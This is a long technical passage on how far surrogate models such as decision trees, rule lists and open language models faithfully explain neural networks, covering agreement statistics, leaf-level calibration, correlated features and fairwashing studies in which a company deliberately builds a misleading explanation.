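A and C give the same label to 985 of the payments. They differ on the 15 that A marks as fraud, where A matches the network on 10 and C on 5. If the two surrogates were equally good, each of these 15 payments would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would then be about 0.30, so the evidence that A agrees with the network more often than C is weak. With three times as many payments and the same proportions, the split would be 30 to 15 and the probability about 0.04.

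For B and C, the split is 40 to 15 and the probability is about 0.001. The agreement tables for A and B don't show which payments each surrogate marks, so readers can't run the test on that pair unless the individual labels are published.

A learned something even if the test gives a high probability, since A's fraud labels match the network's far more often than random ones would. But C never wrongly marks a payment as fraud, and with so few fraud labels in the sample, this almost cancels the agreement A gains from what it learned.

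### Why kappa varies so much when labels are rare

Kappa reflects what A learned, but its value depends heavily on a few payments. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.44 for A's kappa of 0.29. For D, whose network uses both labels equally often, kappa is 0.91 and the interval is only 0.88 to 0.94.

The problem is worse in smaller samples. Suppose an analyst has only 200 payments, of which the network marks 10 and A marks 3. The table shows what happens as the number of shared fraud labels changes:

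| Shared fraud labels | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 95.5% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 96.5% | 0.45 |

One payment changes the agreement rate by one percentage point and kappa by 0.16, so it could determine whether the surrogate is rated "slight", "fair" or "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

Kappa is uncertain here because it divides by 1 − p_e, which is only 0.0635, so it multiplies every change in the agreement rate by about 16. Per-class agreement on the fraud label is also uncertain. For A it is 20%, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 33%.

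The best remedy is to test more payments that the network flags as fraud. If the bank has 20,000 unlabelled payments, the network will flag about 1,000 of them, and the interval for A's per-class agreement narrows to between 18% and 23%. If running the models takes a lot of compute, the analyst can test equal numbers of flagged and unflagged payments and then weight the results by how often the network normally assigns each label. Without the weighting, the agreement rate and kappa would describe a population in which the network flags half of all payments.

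### Estimating agreement at each leaf

A surrogate tree divides the inputs among its leaves, so an analyst can measure agreement separately at each leaf. A user would then know whether the rule that applies to a particular case reliably describes the network. But each leaf receives only some of the evaluation inputs, which makes its agreement rate less precise than the rate for the whole tree. If a leaf receives 20 inputs and matches the network on 18, the 95% Wilson interval for its agreement rate runs from 70% to 97%.

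Johansson and colleagues use a method called Venn-Abers calibration, which combines information from several leaves. It works for two labels, and they applied it as follows:

1. Set aside a third of the training data as a calibration set. Train the network on the rest and fit the tree to the network's labels.
2. Give every input a score, the share of training inputs in its leaf that the network labelled positive.
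3. For a new input, suppose that the network labels it negative. Add it to the calibration set, then fit a curve that predicts the share of positive labels from the score and never falls as the score rises. The curve's value at the new input's score is one end of an interval.
4. Repeat step 3, supposing that the network labels the input positive. This gives the other end.

The interval is wide when few calibration inputs have similar scores and narrow when many do, because adding one more input then hardly changes the curve.

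Johansson and colleagues demonstrated the method on a network with five hidden layers that predicts whether a molecule blocks CYP2C19, an enzyme that helps the body process drugs. One leaf of the tree predicts that molecules with a LogP (a measure of solubility) of at most 1.2 don't block the enzyme, and the interval for its fidelity is 96.1% to 100%. Another leaf covers molecules with a LogP above 2.5 and a certain share of carbon atoms with a particular type of bonding. Its interval is 45.1% to 65.6%, so they label it "indecisive". A chemist could use the first leaf to check whether the network's behaviour makes sense, but should not rely on the tree for molecules in the indecisive leaf.

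Calibration reduced the average gap between estimated and actual agreement from 6.4 to 1.8 percentage points across the 25 data sets. The published table shows a slightly larger gap after calibration on three data sets, but the trees there already agreed with their networks about 95% of the time or more. Setting data aside lowered the networks' average accuracy from 80.6% to 79.9% and barely changed the trees' agreement, which was 88.2% compared with 88.3%.

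A bank with a finished network can avoid the loss of accuracy by using recent unlabelled payments as the calibration set, because the method needs only the labels that the network assigns. It should repeat the calibration when the payments change, since the intervals are valid only for inputs from the same source as the calibration set.

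## Does high agreement show that the surrogate explains the network?

Two models can give the same labels for different reasons if the features they use carry nearly the same information. A small tree can therefore agree with a network on 97% of test inputs while relying on different features, although people tend to read the tree's splits and conclude that the network decides on the same grounds.

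### Two features that go together

Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan whenever the applicant has an overdraft, and ignores everything else. A surrogate tree has a single test, which refuses anyone who missed a bill payment in the past year. People with overdrafts often miss payments, so the two features usually occur together:

| Overdraft | Missed payment | Applicants | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
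| yes | yes | 480 | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | 490 | grant | grant |
| yes | no | 20 | refuse | grant |
| no | yes | 10 | grant | refuse |

The models agree on 970 of the 1,000 applicants, or 97%. Kappa is 0.94, and per-class agreement is 96% on refusals and 98% on grants. If each model predicted defaults correctly for 80% of applicants, error consistency would be 0.91. The tree does well on every measure in the earlier sections, but it misrepresents how the network works, because the network doesn't use missed payments.

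Inputs that break the correlation reveal the mistake. If we remove the overdraft from the records of the 480 applicants with both features and run both models again, the network grants all 480 loans and the tree still refuses them, so agreement on these inputs is 0%. The mistake also matters to applicants, because the network would still refuse someone who read the tree and paid every bill on time for a year but kept the overdraft.

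Held-out applicants from the same source don't help much, because their features have the same correlation. Only 30 in 1,000 are exceptions to that correlation, and an analyst would expect a one-test tree to disagree with its network that often anyway.

A tree algorithm given all 1,000 records and both features would avoid this mistake, because the overdraft test separates the network's labels perfectly. It could still choose missed payments if the analyst left overdrafts out of its inputs or used a small sample. A random sample of 50 applicants has about a 22% chance of including nobody who breaks the correlation, in which case the two tests fit equally well.

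TREPAN draws each feature separately, so many of its made-up applicants would have an overdraft or a missed payment but not both. But, as with Craven's telephone faults, the inputs that best show which features a network uses may not resemble the cases it will be applied to.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, included race as a feature, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But most such tools use age and criminal history, which were correlated with race in all the data Rudin had studied, so a surrogate that uses race can imitate a model that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through these correlations. If so, ProPublica's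 model is a wrong account of how COMPAS works, though COMPAS could still be unfair, since a model can treat racial groups very differently without using race.

### Do the closest copies use the same features?

Mairhöfer and colleagues tested this directly in their forest comparison. Besides comparing predictions, they compared the variables in each readable model with the variables that the forest's trees split on, and called the result structural similarity.

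In the exclusive-or simulation, RuleFit, which combines rules with linear terms, matched the forest's labels best but had low structural similarity. ART, which builds a new tree to resemble the trees in the forest, balanced the two best. In two of the regression simulations, MRT, which picks the most typical tree in the forest, was closest to the forest in the variables it used but furthest from it in its predictions.

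The two kinds of similarity sometimes occurred together. MRT was best on both in the digit task without irrelevant features. Ten methods used exactly the same variables as the forest in a simulation, but only two variables were available.

Low structural similarity isn't always a serious fault. A forest of 500 trees uses many variables, including some unrelated to the outcome, and a tree with five to nine tests can't include them all. MRT's trees made between 25 and 76 decisions in the classification simulations, and in two of the three they included most of the irrelevant variables. A small surrogate that leaves such variables out may represent the task better while representing the forest less well. The similarity measure also compares only which variables appear, not how the models use them. Still, the exclusive-or result is clear evidence that a method can have the highest agreement while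 relying on different variables, and Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that agreement alone is not enough to explain a forest.

### Surrogates that hide a feature

Correlated features can make a surrogate misleading by accident, but someone can also use them to mislead people on purpose. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even perfect agreement on the data doesn't prevent this. In their proof, the original model gives label 1 when feature x₂ is at least 0, and the surrogate gives label 1 when x₁ is at least 0. The two features always have the same value in the data, so the models always agree there. But x₂ could be a feature people consider unacceptable, and the surrogate would show them only x₁, which they expect to see.

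Real features are rarely identical, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a condition for the general case. They call a model acceptable if it includes the features that people want and none that they reject. The condition uses three quantities:

- L is the disagreement rate between the original model and its best readable surrogate, acceptable or not.
- ε_R is the disagreement rate between the original model and the best acceptable model of any kind.
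- ε_A is the agreement lost when a readable surrogate of that acceptable model must also be acceptable.

Some acceptable surrogate then disagrees with the original model on at most L + 2ε_R + ε_A of inputs. If L and ε_R are each 1% and ε_A is 0.5%, this bound is 3.5%, so someone could present a surrogate that never mentions the rejected feature and still has at least 96.5% agreement. ε_R is small when other features reveal the rejected one, as postcodes can reveal race.

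They then tested whether such surrogates mislead people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, and asked 47 law students which of the 37 features a model should use to predict who would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include past jail terms and past failures to appear in court.

Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two wanted features. Its accuracy was 83.3%, and because it was a set of readable rules, they could show it to students directly. They fitted three surrogates to it and randomly assigned each of 41 students to see one surrogate or the model itself. The students then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

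| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement rate | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

The surrogates' agreement rates are within 1.6 points of each other, but trust in the same model ranged from 10% to 88%. Trust varied this much even though the researchers had told students that the explanations showed only correlations. Each group had only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% could be luck. But the gap between students who saw race and gender in the rules and those who didn't is far too large to be explained that way.

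Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated the search for flattering surrogates. They imagine a company whose customers sue over unfair decisions and demand an explanation. The company labels the customers' records with its model and searches for a rule list that minimises

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Aïvodji and colleagues used their algorithm, LaundryML, to generate 50 rule lists that copy a random forest for each of 12 settings of two parameters, β and λ. A larger β produces fairer-looking rules that copy the model less closely, and a larger λ produces shorter lists. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often they receive the positive label. They kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the random forest and chose the one with the highest agreement.

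| Data set | Forest's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

They also ran FairML, a tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's output. In the income data, gender was the second most influential feature in the forest and the least influential in the rule list. In the reoffending data, race ranked fifth in the forest and thirteenth in the rule list. An auditor who examined only the rule lists would think gender and race hardly mattered.

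The reoffending list is a poor copy, and its 74.8% agreement should make an auditor suspicious. A dominant class probably accounts for much of the 90.8% agreement on the income data. In the study by Balagopalan and colleagues, a neural network labelled 80% of people in an income data set as earning below $50,000. If the forest did the same, a constant surrogate would agree with it on 80% of people and have an unfairness of 0, because it treats everyone alike. The rule list's gain over that surrogate would be 0.54.

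A dishonest company might lose fewer than nine points of agreement. Suppose the forest labels men as high earners at a rate 13 percentage points higher than women, and a third of the people are women. A surrogate could remove the whole difference by giving the high-earner label to another 13% of the women. This would change about 4% of all labels, so agreement could be about 96% with no measured unfairness. Short rules that change just those labels might be difficult to find, but high agreement doesn't rule them out.

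LaundryML can also justify single decisions. For each of 2,634 women the forest had rejected in the income data, it found a rule list that gave the same label as the forest and had zero unfairness among similar people.

This trick depends on the auditor seeing only the surrogate. An auditor who can run the forest can count how often it gives the positive label to each group. Checking agreement on new cases would also help, because Aïvodji and colleagues found that agreement tended to be slightly lower on people outside the group that the rules were fitted to.

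### Many copies, equally close

A company can choose a convenient surrogate only if several exist. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) studies how much such copies can differ. Its copies are neural networks rather than readable models, and they come from model stealing, where an outsider queries a model and trains a copy on its answers.

For each task, they trained one network and stole it with two methods. They then made variants of each copy by dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of a network's units, with 5,000 variants at each dropout rate from 1% to 10%. On three tasks that use US census data, the copies had fairly high agreement with the original. Agreement stayed above 91% on all three tasks for one stealing method, and was mostly above 85% for the other on the hardest task, predicting income.

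On the income task, even with dropout of at most 3%, the variant that differed most from the stolen copy labeled 8% to 10% of people differently. The figure was 4% to 5% for predicting employment and close to zero for predicting whether people had moved house. The variants also differed in how equally they treated Black and white people, especially on the income and employment tasks.

The 8% to 10% figure is a better guide to how much the choice of copy matters than the share of people who received a different label from at least one variant. That share was between 20% and 74% on the income task and reached 100% on the house-move task, but it depends on the number of variants. If each of 5,000 variants changed the label of a different 0.02% of people, everyone would receive a conflicting label, although any two variants would agree on almost everyone.

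All the variants are slightly modified versions of one stolen copy, so copies of other designs might differ more. The agreement rate limits how often two copies can give different labels, because they can do so only on inputs where at least one disagrees with the network. If each agrees with the network on 95% of inputs, their labels can differ on at most 10%.

Two surrogates can match the network's label for different reasons. If the network refuses an applicant, one surrogate tree might do so because of an overdraft and another because of a missed payment. Both labels match the network's, so comparing labels can't establish which reason is the network's. If the trees gave different labels, anyone with access to the network could run it to find out which was right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence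 equally well.

### Must a surrogate be wrong?

Rudin objects more generally to explaining a network with a second model. She argues that a surrogate that agreed perfectly with the network would make the network unnecessary, and that one with less than perfect agreement must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate with 90% agreement gives a wrong explanation a tenth of the time, and users who can't tell when this happens can't trust the explanation or the network.

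Rudin concludes that people should use readable models from the start when decisions have serious consequences. In her experience, these models are usually about as accurate as complicated ones when the features are meaningful. For example, a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. If such a model exists, people can use it instead of the neural network and don't need a surrogate.

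The first half of her argument holds only if the surrogate agrees with the network on every possible input. The surrogate that uses x₁ in place of x₂ agrees perfectly on the data, but it would be a risky replacement for the original because the two features might not stay identical. A surrogate that agrees on every possible input responds to any change of input exactly as the network does, so it could safely replace the network. However, people may be unable to read it, because a single tree equivalent to a forest can be very large. A smaller tree that sometimes disagrees with the forest may be the only version a person can follow.

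Rudin's worry about the tenth of cases where the labels differ is weaker when users can run both models, because they can check whether the labels match in a particular case and ignore the surrogate's explanation if they don't. This check doesn't address her other objection, that a surrogate may use completely different features even when the labels match. She suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name would fit the tree in the loan example, which correctly summarises whom the network refuses.

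*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that scientists often learn from simplified models. Physicists, for example, can learn about motion from frictionless surfaces, which do not exist. On this view, a simplified explanation of a network can also give real understanding if people know where and how it is inaccurate.

That condition can be met for a tree's labels, because Johansson and colleagues' estimates for each leaf show where the labels are unreliable. It is harder to meet for features, because an agreement rate doesn't show whether the tree uses the same features as the network. The user of the loan tree wouldn't know that missed payments only stand in for overdrafts, so the defence would not cover that tree until someone had tested it in another way.

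*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes a further criticism, that even an explanation that reproduced a system's reasoning would not justify accepting the system's output, because the reasoning might be bad. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a similar point about science, that a faithful explanation shows scientists what a model relies on but not whether the phenomenon works the same way. For example, TREPAN's heart-disease tree counts high fasting blood sugar as a sign of a healthy heart. If the network uses blood sugar this way, the tree is right about the network, but doctors still shouldn't conclude that high blood sugar protects the heart.

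### Changing inputs to test the reasons

The loan example suggests a way to test whether a surrogate labels cases for the same reasons as the network. An analyst changes one feature at a time, runs both models again, and records whether each label changes. Reversing the overdraft feature changes the network's label for all 1,000 applicants but none of the tree's labels, while reversing missed payments changes all of the tree's labels and none of the network's.

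Like the agreement rate, the score can be high just because one outcome, here "no change", is much more common than the others. Suppose the records contain 18 other features that neither model uses. Changing any of these leaves both labels as they were, so the models respond alike to 18 of the 20 features and score 90%. Counting only the changes that alter at least one model's label brings the score back to 0%.

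Some researchers already combine such tests with agreement. Biloš and colleagues, for example, required their rules to pass an experiment on the network's internal parts. In a version for users, Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students question the bail model through different surrogates, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, a share close to the 9.1% among students who saw its actual rules. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that people are harder to mislead when they can choose the questions.

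The largest test of this kind compares language models. Researchers can't see inside models that companies offer only as online services, so they often study an open model, whose weights are public, and hope that the findings apply to the closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well eleven models could stand in for one another. Nobody had trained these models to copy each other, so they are surrogates in a looser sense than TREPAN's trees. The study separates three kinds of agreement:

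- **Observational:** do the models give similar answers? For yes-or-no questions, the researchers compared the log-odds of "yes".
- **Causal:** do the models respond similarly when the input changes? The researchers removed one sentence at a time and compared the changes in log-odds.
- **Structural:** do similar things happen inside the models? Only open models allow this comparison.

They scored each kind by the squared correlation between two models, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. The table gives the median over all pairs of models:

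| Questions | Similarity of answers | Similarity of responses to removed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is yes, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is no, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Over all questions, the models agree on the answers much more than on which sentences matter. The same was true elsewhere in 360 of 385 comparisons across several data sets and ways of removing text. But the gap nearly disappears when the questions all have the same correct answer, and it reverses when both models are also right. Much of the similarity in the first row comes from both models being able to tell "yes" questions from "no" questions, just as two accurate classifiers often agree without copying each other. The last two rows exaggerate the reversal because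 they include only questions on which both models lean the same way, and this narrower range lowers the correlation between their answers.

The second column is therefore more informative. The models' responses to removed sentences are moderately similar in every row. A score of 0.451 is well above the 0.175 that Chlenski and colleagues got by shuffling the responses, but well below the highest score that measurement noise would allow, which they estimated to be at least 0.913. When they removed single words instead of sentences, the score fell to 0.168, while the similarity of answers stayed at 0.719.

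Internal similarity was no better evidence. The open models' attention fell on largely the same parts of the text, with a median score of 0.904, but one model's attention predicted almost nothing about how another responded to removed sentences (below 0.01). So looking inside a surrogate doesn't replace testing how both models respond to changes.

A moderately similar model can still be useful for some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. On the third of questions where Qwen's results indicated the strongest support for the answer from a single sentence, its predictions were correct 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing and 63% for choosing the sentence with the most words in common. On the other questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Researchers can tell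 the two groups apart without access to GPT-4o's internals, so they know when to rely on Qwen.

Tests that change inputs can create inputs that would never occur. A passage with a sentence missing may no longer make sense, and a loan applicant aged 20 with 30 years of employment can't exist. Two models may respond differently to such an applicant even if they agree on every real one. An analyst can reduce the problem by changing a feature only to values that occur among similar applicants. But if two features always vary together in real cases, there may be no realistic input that shows which one the network uses.
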